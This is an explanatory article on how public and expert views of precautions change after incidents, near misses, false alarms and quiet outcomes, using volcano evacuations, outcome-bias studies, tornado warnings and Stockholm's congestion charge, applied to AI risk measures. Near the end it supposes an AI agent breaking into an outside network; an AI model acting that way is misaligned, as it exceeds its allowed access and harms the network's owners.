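# How public and expert attitudes to AI risk measures shift after incidents and near misses

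## What do an incident, a near miss and a quiet outcome tell us about a precaution?

People keep arguing about a precaution after the danger has passed. They look at what happened, conclude that the measure worked, failed or was never needed, and judge the next proposed measure accordingly. Researchers have studied this for natural disasters, epidemics, terrorism and nuclear accidents. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, where governments and companies have to choose between cheap routine checks and costly interventions against harms that may never occur.

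La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, erupted on 8 July 1976 after a year of increasing earthquakes. Scientists argued in public over whether new magma was rising. One report of fresh volcanic glass in the ash suggested that it was, but the report later turned out to be wrong. On 15 August the authorities ordered about 70,000 people to leave, and the evacuation lasted four to six months. The volcano threw out old, cold ash and rock in 26 explosions, but the devastating magmatic eruption the authorities feared never came, and nobody died. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) ranks the episode among the most costly eruptions of the twentieth century and reports that some people still see the evacuation as unnecessary.

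Whether the evacuation was unnecessary depends on what the authorities could have known. In *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (2014), Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues fed the monitoring data of the time into a Bayesian network, a model that links observations to hidden causes through probabilities. For 31 August 1976, the network gave a probability of about 50% for no eruption and about 40% for a magmatic eruption. That is a very high risk for a town on the slope, and Hincks and colleagues conclude that a formal analysis could have supported the decision to evacuate. So the evacuation can have been reasonable even if it saved few lives or none.

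### Terms

An *incident* is an event in which a system causes real harm or enters a place it is not allowed to enter. Experts working with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a narrower definition for AI. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* calls an event an "AI incident" if it leads to actual harm (to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment) and an "AI hazard" if it could plausibly lead to such harm. An AI system that broke into a company's network and damaged nothing would be an incident under the wider definition but might be only a hazard under the OECD's.

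A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by luck. The US aviation table *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* separates encounters in which only chance kept two aircraft apart from those in which they would probably have collided if neither pilot had acted. Successful evasive action is some evidence that the safeguards work, but a gap of less than 100 feet left by chance is not, even though the aircraft land safely in both cases.

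A *false alarm* is a warning that is not followed by the harm it predicted. Competent forecasters issue many of them. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on US weather warnings, reports a false alarm rate of 0.76 for tornado warnings in 2003, which means that about three in four were not followed by a tornado. A forecaster can issue a false alarm without having made a mistake. Someone who puts the chance of an eruption at 40% expects no eruption six times out of ten.

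A *precaution* is any measure people take to prevent or limit a harm that has not yet happened. It is an *emergency measure* if the authorities impose it quickly, at high cost or by compulsion, because they perceive an acute danger. A *quiet outcome* occurs when someone takes a precaution and the feared harm does not follow. The Guadeloupe evacuation was an emergency measure with a quiet outcome.

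People who debate AI risk also speak of a *warning shot*, a limited incident that might persuade people to act before a far worse one. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) notes that writers use this and related terms inconsistently, and cites a definition under which only a global catastrophe qualifies. It also gives examples in which the alarm had little to do with the damage. The cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, harmed nobody and had little relevance to genetically modified food, yet AI Impacts lists it among the events behind a sharp rise in European opposition to such food.

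### Four cells, each with a missing half

After a scare, the public can usually find out whether anyone took the precaution and whether harm followed. Each of the four possible combinations is consistent with at least two explanations.

| | Harm followed | No harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Measure taken** | The measure was useless, or it kept a worse harm from happening | The measure worked, or there was nothing to prevent, or luck did the work (the quiet outcome) |
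| **Measure not taken** | The measure would have helped, or the harm would have come anyway | The danger was never real, or it was real and luck held (sometimes a near miss) |

We can't tell which story is right because we can't see what would have happened under the other choice. Guadeloupe is easier to judge than most cases because an evacuation doesn't affect the volcano. If no magmatic eruption came while the towns were empty, almost certainly none would have come if people had stayed. But that shows only how one crisis ended, not what else could have happened. *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* uses Guadeloupe to illustrate a method for estimating the other possible outcomes from the evidence of the time. A vaccine, a strengthened dam or a halt to an AI project is harder to judge because each acts on the source of the danger. If nothing goes wrong afterwards, the measure may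 have removed the danger, or there may never have been any.

In the *preparedness paradox*, a successful precaution removes the visible evidence that it was needed. Some people call this the prevention paradox, a name that epidemiologists already use for something else. The usual examples are computer repairs before the year 2000 and measures against pandemics. Vaccination officials face the paradox routinely. In *Between individualism and social solidarity in vaccination policy*, a study of Israel's 2013 oral polio vaccine campaign, a public health physician explains that persuading parents would be much easier after a case of polio than before one. Aviation has a version too. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) observes that the fewer accidents the industry has, the less it can learn from them.

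The paradox explains why a useful precaution may look pointless, but people who invoke it tend to overlook that a useless precaution looks pointless too. The same argument can therefore be used to defend an expensive mistake. A quiet period after a precaution is weak evidence for or against its usefulness, and a small calculation shows how weak that evidence is.

### One quiet outcome in numbers

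Suppose an observer believes, before anything happens, that there is a 50% chance the threat is not real, a 25% chance it is real and the measure works, and a 25% chance it is real and the measure is useless. If the threat is not real, no harm will occur. If it is real and the measure works, the chance of no harm is 90%. If it is real and the measure is useless, the chance of no harm is still 60%, because even real threats often cause no harm.

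The authorities then adopt the measure, and no harm follows. To apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, the observer multiplies each of the three starting probabilities by the chance of seeing no harm under that possibility, then divides each product by the sum of all three.

| Possibility | Before | Chance of no harm | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
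| No real threat | 50% | 1.0 | 0.500 | 57% |
| Real threat, measure works | 25% | 0.9 | 0.225 | 26% |
| Real threat, measure useless | 25% | 0.6 | 0.150 | 17% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.875 | 100% |

After one quiet outcome, an observer should think it slightly more likely that there was no threat and slightly less likely that the measure is useless. The probability that the measure averted a real danger barely changes, so the outcome should not make anyone trust the measure much more or much less.

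The observer would have learned far more from harm. The three products would then be 0, 0.025 and 0.1, so the probability would be 80% that the measure is useless and 20% that it works. This asymmetry comes from the arithmetic and involves no bias. The 20% is easy to forget, but it remains because a working measure can still fail.

The result depends heavily on the starting beliefs. A sceptic who begins at 80% for "no real threat", with the rest split evenly between the other two possibilities, ends at 84%. A believer who begins at 60% for "real threat, measure works", 30% for "useless" and 10% for "no real threat" ends at 66% for "real threat, measure works". Both have applied the rule correctly to the same quiet outcome, and each is now slightly surer of their original opinion.

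Repeated quiet outcomes give only limited help in judging a measure. After five in a row, assuming each is an independent test of the same threat, the probability of "useless" has fallen to about 3%, but "no real threat" has risen to 75% and "measure works" has fallen to 22%. The more effective a measure is, the harder it is to distinguish from one against an imaginary danger. If it prevented harm every time, the two would have identical records, and no number of quiet outcomes could separate them. The observer would need other evidence, such as tests of how the measure works or what happened in places that went without it.

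### Why people judge the decision by its result

Most people do not do this calculation. They are prone to *outcome bias*, which means they judge a decision partly by how things turned out and not only by what the decision-maker knew at the time. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) is the classic demonstration. In its first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated the same decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count.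 Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

The design gave everyone the 8% figure to rule out *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome looked beforehand once it is known. In ordinary life, this bias can add to the outcome's effect on how people judge the decision itself. A person who learns of a death may think both that the risk was obviously high and that the decision was bad even for the risk as stated.

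A third experiment is closer to the case of a precaution. Forty people rated decisions about simple gambles, including a man's choice of a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300, after learning what the rejected gamble would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. After a real precaution, nobody learns what would have happened without it, so people presumably infer this from what they already believe. If so, outcome bias after a quiet outcome will lead people to credit the measure if they think disaster was coming, but to resent its burden if they think nothing was.

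Another of Baron and Hershey's cases suggests that people also like precautions for their own sake. A woman had a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her doctor had agreed to treat it at once only if the chance reached 20%. The available X-ray was costly and carried some danger, and even a positive result would raise the chance only to about 17%, so ordering it made no sense. The 41 students who rated these cases nevertheless gave ordering the X-ray 16.8 when the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 when she had cancer. They gave skipping it −1.0 and −9.3 respectively. Ordering the X-ray thus scored well above skipping it, even when the woman who had it turned out to have cancer and the woman who skipped it was healthy. Perhaps the students didn't work out the probabilities, but few citizens do so when they judge a safety rule.

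The fifth experiment is the most relevant to the politics of the next measure, because it measured trust in future decisions. In it, 111 students imagined that a classmate chose for both of them which of two decks to draw a card from, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. Among students whose classmate tried the unknown deck first and won, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing. Among those whose classmate tried it first and lost, 3 became more willing and 12 less. Yet the losing classmate had reasoned better, by abandoning the unknown deck after it produced a black card, while the winner abandoned it after a red one. About half of the students in these two groups didn't change their minds.

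These were small samples of students at one university. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 participants, each of whom saw only one ending, and registered their analysis plan in advance. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. When the patient had made the decision, the gap was 0.77. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, a much smaller share than among the original students, and even they rated the decision higher after success. Most of the online sample thought that outcomes *should* count, so their "bias" was closer to a considered view than to a mistake.

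No group in the replication rated the decision without learning the outcome, so we cannot tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. The effect also may not extend to every kind of judgement, since *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to confirm an earlier finding that chance outcomes change how ethical a decision seems.

It is sometimes reasonable to judge a decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey point out that a result can be fair evidence when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not, or when people can use it to estimate the odds for similar decisions later. Both conditions often hold for technology companies, which know far more about their products than the public does. A bad result is then a reason to suspect that the company ignored something. It is a mistake to keep judging the decision by its result once the relevant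 facts are known.

### What polls measure, and which AI measures are at issue

Polls on "attitudes to AI risk" can mix up four different things. *Perceived risk* is how likely and how severe a person thinks the harm is. *Support for a named measure* is whether the person would accept a particular rule along with its drawbacks. *Salience* is how important the person thinks the issue is compared with others, such as prices or health care. *Behaviour* is what the person does, such as how they vote or whether they stop using a product.

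Worry about a threat and belief that a precaution works can move separately, and sometimes in opposite directions. In the worked example, the probability of a real threat fell from 50% to 43% after the quiet outcome, while the probability that the measure works *if* the threat is real rose from 50% to 60%. A pollster would therefore report a decline if they asked about worry but a gain if they asked about effectiveness. Behaviour is tied even more loosely to these beliefs. *Do first responders and populations perceive risks similarly?* describes a "risk perception paradox" in which people who are well aware of a danger fail to prepare for it, because they accept it in return for some benefit, leave the matter to others or lack the money. On Guadeloupe, by contrast, Hincks and colleagues record that 25,000 people fled on the day of the first explosion without any official order, and that two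 days later the prefect asked the population to return to normal life.

The disputed AI measures mostly concern frontier models and AI agents. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI agent uses such a model to carry out a task over many steps, operating software and other tools with little human direction. The main precautions are testing before release, reporting incidents to an authority or the public, delaying release, temporarily halting development or use, and ordering the shutdown of a running system. Testing and reporting are usually routine, while a halt or shutdown that a government imposes at short notice is an emergency measure.

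These measures also differ in how much they let people learn about what would have happened without them. A test before release can catch a model doing something dangerous, and the developer can then show what it held back. Reporting makes near misses available for study, and the Flight Safety Foundation recommends treating each rare event as a detailed story instead of a single data point. If the authorities shut a system down, investigators may still be able to examine it. But if a halt stops developers from ever building a model, there is nothing to examine, and the public must judge one of the costliest precautions on the list almost entirely from the fact that nothing happened.

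## Do near misses and false alarms make people more careful or less?

In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated ahead of Hurricane Bertha, but it struck North Carolina. For those who had left, Bertha was both a false alarm and a near miss. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, they had to decide again whether to leave. One family might have concluded from Bertha that hurricanes come close, another that forecasters exaggerate, and a third that it could have stayed at home.

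Researchers have mostly studied near misses with experiments and false alarms with surveys and casualty records. In the experiments, people tend to become less careful after a near miss, but describing the near miss slightly differently can undo this. Some studies link frequent false alarms to fewer people taking shelter and more deaths, while others find no such link. Most people have little idea how often warnings turn out to be false.

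### The lucky manager

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. The manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which chance helped avert failure. Both the students and the NASA participants rated the manager similarly after the near miss and the success, but significantly differently after the failure.

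This is a form of outcome bias. If luck saved the mission, the manager's decisions were closer to those of someone who failed than to those of someone who succeeded. An organisation that counts the episode as a success won't examine what nearly went wrong, which Dillon and Tinsley call a lost chance to learn for both the manager and the organisation.

Dillon and Tinsley's later experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do next. According to their online supplement, everyone in one experiment saw the same data on failures, and the near-miss group read one extra paragraph about past near misses. In another, students earned payoffs for running a vehicle's daily operations and could look up estimates of the damage to its wheels. People who knew of near misses chose the riskier option more often.

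Dillon and Tinsley found that after near misses people felt less at risk, but did not necessarily think failure had become less probable. This does not fit well with the explanation that people are reasoning as good Bayesians, who would lower their estimate of the chance of failure because a system that has come close to failing several times and never failed may be tougher than the engineers thought. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling of risk comes from association (last time was fine) while the probability estimate comes from following rules, so the two can differ. If so, telling people the correct probability will not restore their caution, because they may already accept it.

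The effect also appeared with hazards that households face. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), the participants were members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters. They first decided how much flood insurance to buy. According to a Newswise summary, those who had had a near miss with flood damage bought less cover than the others, and some bought none. Participants then decided whether to evacuate from a hurricane, and those who had earlier escaped by chance were less willing to go. In both tasks, participants had information that pointed to a high risk. The specialists behaved like everyone else, although choosing one's own insurance is not the same as making a professional forecast.

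### The same escape, described in two ways

If a mudslide stops at a row of trees just above a house, the owner can truthfully say that the house survived a mudslide or that it would have been destroyed without the trees. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls an escape *resilient* when people take it as a sign that they or their defences can cope, and *vulnerable* when they take it as a sign of how exposed they are.

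Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested responses to near misses among people with varying real experience of such hazards. They used three settings: evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. When participants saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, they underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions. When they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, this effect disappeared and they took more. The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced the abstract in a blog post, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), where a reader commented that he had once been stabbed in the cheek, two inches from losing an eye and two inches from being missed entirely.

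A small detail can change how people interpret a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, gave participants a hurricane threat with no history, a past near miss with no bad consequences, or a past near miss with conspicuous bad ones. The near miss without bad consequences made people less likely to protect themselves than either alternative. A detail about harm, even harm to something else, reminds people what the storm could have done.

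It is less certain that the "almost got hit" version makes people more careful than having no near miss at all. Dillon's summary compares people who had that version with people who had the reassuring one. A frightening description may therefore only bring caution back to its normal level, rather than prompt the stronger precautions that some hope for from a "wake-up call".

Dillon and Tinsley also looked for the reason. People's general willingness to take risks was the same whichever history they read, but those who read about an escape without damage felt more optimistic in general, and their optimism statistically accounted for part of the drop in protective action. This analysis can't prove that optimism was the cause, since something else may have affected both. It does agree with the earlier finding that people's feelings about the danger change more than the odds they would give.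 Dillon adds that people seem to change their sense of how bad the consequences would be, not how likely the event is.

Personality may also play a part. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* (2017) describes a scale of how strongly a person tends towards one interpretation of near misses or the other, developed from an initial 21 questions and 298 online respondents. If this tendency is stable, two neighbours can draw opposite lessons from the same storm even if they heard the same account of it.

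Left to themselves, most people seem to find near misses reassuring. AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, argues that most people see near misses as false alarms until something bad happens, and that safety professionals are nearly alone in seeing them as warnings. According to AIHA, the public takes the absence of harm as a sign that precautions are no longer needed.

### When is reassurance reasonable?

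Feeling safer after a near miss isn't always a mistake. The yearly risk of a flood is the chance of a bad storm multiplied by the chance that such a storm floods the town. Suppose a resident puts these at 10% and 50%, which makes the yearly risk 5%. If a storm then arrives and the town stays dry, the resident could sensibly raise the chance of a storm to 12.5% and lower the chance that it floods the town to 40%, which leaves the yearly risk at 5%. A neighbour who started with the same estimates but considered only that the storm came would end at 6.25%, and one who considered only that the town stayed dry would end at 4%.

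How much weight each half deserves depends on whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm, as it does when aircraft nearly collide. Investigators can often find out which. Members of the public usually have to rely on someone else's account, and the person with the best information is often the one who would look worst if luck had prevented the harm.

Most experiments so far come from the same few researchers and use imagined situations, so tests by other people and in other settings are valuable. PsyPost reports on one such test, by Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey, of how pilots make decisions about flying in bad weather. The results suggest that pilots may draw the wrong lessons from close calls. Most participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience, so the result may not apply to airline crews.

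Organisations do learn from some near misses. A study by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, summarised in Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, found that large US airlines learned from close calls. But the researchers warn that an airline may take an averted collision as proof that its safety systems are good enough, and then stop looking for faults. Airlines have much stronger reasons to study close calls than members of the public who hear about an incident once in the news.

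The best evidence from a real event comes from Florida, where forecasters expected Hurricane Dorian to hit in 2019 but it never made landfall. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, interviewed 871 people in flood-prone areas by telephone during the threat, between 29 August and 2 September. Several months later, 255 of the same households answered again, and they were less worried about flooding than they had been during the threat.

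This fits the experiments but adds little support, because almost anyone would worry less once a Category 5 hurricane had gone away. To show that Dorian's near miss left people complacent, the researchers needed to find less worry than before the storm appeared, or less than in a similar place that Dorian never threatened. But their first interviews took place when alarm was already high. Only 12% of the people they first approached took part, and the average respondent was 62.

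### Do people stop listening to false alarms?

Many weather officials fear that if they issue too many false alarms, people will stop taking shelter. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) cites Breznitz (1984) for this *cry wolf* hypothesis. It holds that each false alarm makes the next tornado warning less believable, so people become less willing to interrupt what they are doing.

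Whether false alarms make people less careful matters because forecasters who try to avoid them tend to miss more tornadoes. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, note that the US false alarm rate for tornadoes has fallen since 2012, but forecasters also detect a smaller share of tornadoes and give people less time to react. If false alarms do little harm, this was probably a bad trade-off.

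The most worrying evidence is that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where false alarms were more common. Simmons and Sutter (2009) reported this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which compared casualties from 1986 onwards and allowed for other factors, including how frequent and strong the tornadoes were and how much warning people had. Trainor and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Simmons and Sutter in which a high false alarm rate raised the likelihood of casualties by 29–40%.

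That would be a large effect, but casualty records don't show whether the victims ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways the model left out. Simmons and Sutter treat casualties as an indirect measure of how people respond.

Trainor and colleagues measured behaviour more directly. They telephoned 804 people after 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month, and asked what each person had done. For each extra percentage point in a county's false alarm rate, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 2% lower, and the odds of taking shelter were about 5% lower. If that relationship held over ten points, the odds of taking shelter would be almost 40% lower.

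Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" in interpreting the link between false alarms and action. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and however many people answered, there were at most 17 different county false alarm rates to compare. Each county's rate also included the year of the event, so a tornado strike would have lowered the rate somewhat while giving residents a more visible reason to take shelter. Some of the apparent effect of false alarms may therefore be due to people seeing a tornado.

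Lim and colleagues, by contrast, found that neither a county's actual false alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had acted on a tornado warning. They surveyed 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states online in the summer of 2016 and matched the answers to each county's warnings over the previous five years. People who *believed* that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, with odds about 1% higher for each extra point.

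| | Actual false alarm rate in the county | False alarm rate people perceive |
|---|---|---|
| **Trainor and colleagues** | Higher rate, less protective action | No clear link with action |
| **Lim and colleagues** | No clear link with action | Higher rate, slightly more action |

Lim and colleagues call the result puzzling, and it would be odd if false alarms made people more careful. Perhaps acting on warnings makes people more aware of false alarms. Someone who hurries to the cellar and then sees no tornado has a good reason to remember the false alarm, while someone who ignores the siren may never learn whether a tornado came. People who thought warnings were accurate were also more likely to act, yet their beliefs about accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about false alarms. That suggests some respondents were reporting how much attention they pay to warnings rather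 than carefully estimating how often warnings fail.

Lim and colleagues also asked people how a false alarm would affect them. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings and 38% that they would second-guess them, so some people evidently agreed with both kinds of statement. More than half would look for further information before deciding what to do, which is sensible before a hurricane but dangerous when a tornado is minutes away. People reported far more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no significant change in anger.

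Other studies found mixed effects from false alarms. Lim and colleagues describe a winter-weather experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) in which lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly improve compliance, and raising it had only a moderate effect. They also cite Ripberger and colleagues (2015), who found that false alarms reduced trust in the National Weather Service and people's intention to respond to later warnings. Missed tornadoes reduced trust too, so forecasters can't protect trust just by issuing fewer warnings. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that in South Carolina, the unnecessary evacuation for Hurricane Bertha played only a minor part in people's decisions about Hurricane Fran.

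Together, these studies make a small or moderate cry-wolf effect more plausible than a large one or none. The surveys that find no effect rely on people's memory of what they did, and the casualty studies don't observe behaviour at all. But many people still take shelter in places where most warnings are false alarms, which would be hard to explain if a few false alarms were enough to make people ignore warnings.

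### Why people misjudge how often warnings fail

Respondents in Lim and colleagues' first two surveys estimated the false alarm rate in their area at 39% on average, but the actual average was 87%. The correlation between estimated and actual rates was about 0.01, so people in counties with many false alarms did not perceive more of them than people elsewhere. Similarly, almost two thirds of Trainor and colleagues' respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official rate was above 50% in most of the areas.

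One reason is that the Weather Service broadcasts warnings widely but does not tell people afterwards which were false alarms, and it does not publicise the yearly rates. Residents also have few cases to learn from. The average county in Lim and colleagues' data had about 13 warnings in five years, so the difference between a false alarm rate of 85% and one of 95% is roughly one tornado.

The public also defines false alarms differently from the Weather Service, which counts a warning as false if the tornado touches down outside the warned area or after the warning has expired. A resident who sees the wreckage in the next town is unlikely to call that a false alarm, and may well call it a near miss. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define "false alarm", 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and 7% thought of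 a siren test or a malfunction. A few said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

People who trusted their local weather forecasters more perceived fewer false alarms, whatever their county's actual false alarm rate. It is hard to know which comes first, since trust may make people forgive a failed warning, and a failed warning may reduce trust.

The distinction between "reasonable but wrong" and "without good cause" is probably the most useful finding here for judging precautions in general. A forecaster who explains why the danger looked real can help people see a false alarm as reasonable, even if they know there was no tornado. But it is still a guess that this would help, because people's definitions of a false alarm did not predict whether they took shelter, and the link between those definitions and the number of false alarms people perceived changed direction once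 Trainor and colleagues adjusted for other factors.

### From a household's choice to a public rule

Nearly all of these studies are about what people do to protect themselves, such as buying insurance, leaving town or going down to the cellar. The people who take these precautions bear most of the burden and get most of the benefit. A public measure spreads the cost over people who may not feel threatened, and an authority can impose it on those who object. Whether a near miss reassures or frightens people, their own precautions may therefore not match their support for public measures. For example, someone who feels reassured might skip flood insurance but still want the city to build a flood wall.

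Some evidence comes closer to politics. The NASA raters were judging a person in charge, and their ratings suggest that a leader who gets lucky can keep a good reputation. Stanford University's *Personal experience and disaster adaptation* describes a survey in wildfire-hit California, where bad personal experiences were among the main factors that led people to accept planned power cuts. A power company imposes those cuts on everyone in an area, so these people were accepting a disruptive collective precaution. But they had suffered harm, and a narrow escape may not have the same effect.

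How often alarms occur also matters. A county may have a dozen tornado warnings in five years, each of which takes up perhaps an hour of a household's time. But a government may order a costly emergency measure only once in a generation, so people can't learn its error rate from experience, and a single false alarm may count for much more than a false tornado warning.

In political debate, people also hear both descriptions of a near miss, whereas in the experiments the researchers chose which one each participant saw. After an AI agent breaks into an outside network and does little damage, the developer can present the outcome as proof that its safeguards held, while critics present it as luck. Dillon raises a similar open question about which view prevails when people who feel they escaped talk to people who feel they were almost hit.

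## Does a costly measure gain support once it is in force and seems to work?

In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers to cross into the inner city, although about two thirds of residents with an opinion were against it. Five years later, about two thirds were in favour. This is an example of *entrenchment*, which means that support for a measure grows or lasts after a government introduces it and it seems to work.

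The preparedness paradox suggests that a successful precaution should lose support because it comes to look pointless. Entrenchment is the opposite tendency, in which a measure gains support once it is in force. The evidence for entrenchment is good for everyday restrictions such as road charges and smoking bans, but much weaker for emergency measures. Laws can also survive for years for reasons that have little to do with public opinion.

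### Four routes to entrenchment

People may *rationalise* a measure because they are stuck with it. Once a ban is in force, people who opposed it find it unpleasant to keep resenting something they can't change, so they start to dwell on its good points or tell themselves that they never cared much about what it forbids. This change can happen within days and doesn't require evidence that the ban works.

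People may also find that the measure burdens them less than they feared. Before it starts, they imagine it imposed on their life as it is now, and opponents describe the worst that could go wrong. Once it is in force, people adjust their habits, and some of the predicted trouble never comes. Someone who learns this can reasonably object less, even if they still doubt that the measure does any good.

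Agencies and interest groups that depend on the measure can form once it is in force. It needs staff, a budget and contractors, and it may raise money that others come to rely on. Those who get work or money from the measure have a strong reason to defend it, while each member of the public bears only a small part of the cost and has little reason to campaign against it. The agency running the measure also knows more about it than anyone else, so politicians deciding whether to keep it will probably ask that agency.

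Finally, politicians may keep a measure they think is useless because they fear being blamed for removing it. Suppose a legislator thinks that a security law does nothing, and that the chance of an attack before the next election is 5% with or without it. If an attack comes after the legislator votes to keep the law, many people will share the blame, but if it comes after a vote to repeal, opponents will bring up that vote for years.

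Rationalisation and lower-than-feared costs work by changing public opinion, but organised interests and fear of blame can keep a measure in place even if public opinion stays the same or turns against it.

### The first days of a new rule

If people rationalise a measure because it is in force, their attitudes should improve as soon as it takes effect, before they can learn anything from experience. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) tested this in three field studies, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. The first used Facebook advertisements to recruit people in San Francisco, which was about to ban the sale of plastic water bottles. People surveyed on the Tuesday after the ban began were more favourable to it than people surveyed on the Tuesday before.

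The second study concerned an Ontario law against smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. All the participants smoked, and they estimated how much of their smoking they did in various places. Some answered again just before the law took effect, and their estimates didn't change. Others answered again just after, and reported that they had done less of their smoking in the forbidden places than they had first said. They seem to have played down how much the law would affect them, which isn't the same as approving of it.

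In the third study, Laurin surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's first inauguration and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to the Trump presidency improved after it began, even among those who had wanted another candidate and those who thought Trump had performed badly at the inauguration. This is the strongest of the three studies because Laurin followed the same people and registered the analysis plan in advance. The San Francisco study compared two groups of volunteers, who may have differed in other ways.

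Laurin concludes that polls taken before a new policy starts will overestimate opposition to it afterwards. But three days or a week is too short for these studies to show whether the improvement lasts.

People may resent a measure most while they think they can still stop it. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012), participants who were told that a restriction was sure to come into effect viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did, and valued the freedom they would lose less. When the same restriction was not certain, participants reacted in the opposite way. The effect also seems to vary between issues. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the US Supreme Court's decision in Roe v. Wade, while attitudes moved less after the court legalised same-sex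 marriage.

Smoking bans provide evidence over a longer period. Ireland banned smoking in indoor workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support for smoke-free public places* (Fong et al., 2006) surveyed Irish smokers before the ban and again after it had been in force for most of a year. Support for a total ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46%, and support for one in workplaces rose from 43% to 67%. The change is striking because these were the people who had to go outside to smoke. But in that time they may have rationalised the ban, found that going outside was no great hardship, or come to like the cleaner air.

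### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm is the most useful case because researchers asked nearly the same question over seven years. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compiles six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the congestion charge.

Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls. The Green party then demanded a full-scale trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government, and got it. According to Access Magazine (2016), this left the Stockholm Social Democrats vulnerable before the 2006 election, while opposition parties campaigned against the charge.

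| When | State of the charge | Would vote yes, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Decided but not started | 43% |
| 2005 | About to start | 34% |
| April 2006 | In force for four months | 53% |
| September 2006 (referendum) | Switched off since the end of July | 53% |
| December 2007 | Back in force for four months | 65% |
| 2010 | In force | 67% |
| 2011 | In force | 68% |

The 2007 and 2010 surveys covered only the city, where support tended to be about three points higher than in the whole county. That difference is far too small to explain the rise.

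Traffic into and out of the charged area fell by about 22% and congestion by 30–50%. Eliasson argues that these effects can't be the main reason support rose, because people's beliefs about them changed much less than their support did. Slightly more people saw benefits in 2006 than before, and by 2010 and 2011 beliefs had returned to about their 2004 level, yet support stayed high. Among those who thought the charge had "some benefits", support rose from a low of 35% to a peak of 77%. Even among those who thought it had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

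Support rose partly because the charge was less of a burden than people had feared. They had expected crowded public transport, traffic jams on the ring roads and technical failures, but these problems didn't appear. Drivers also adapted more easily than they had expected, mostly without noticing. The changes they reported would amount to 5–10% fewer car trips across the boundary, but private trips had actually fallen by about 30%. Among those who paid the charge often, support rose from 15% to 53%. But people without cars, who didn't expect to pay, also became more favourable, so Eliasson doubts that relief about the burden can account for such a large and lasting change.

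A preference for the status quo would help to explain why support rose in every group. But the referendum took place some weeks after the trial had ended, when the status quo was no charge, so voters who simply disliked change had a reason to vote no. Quick rationalisation also does not explain why support rose another 12 points between 2006 and 2007.

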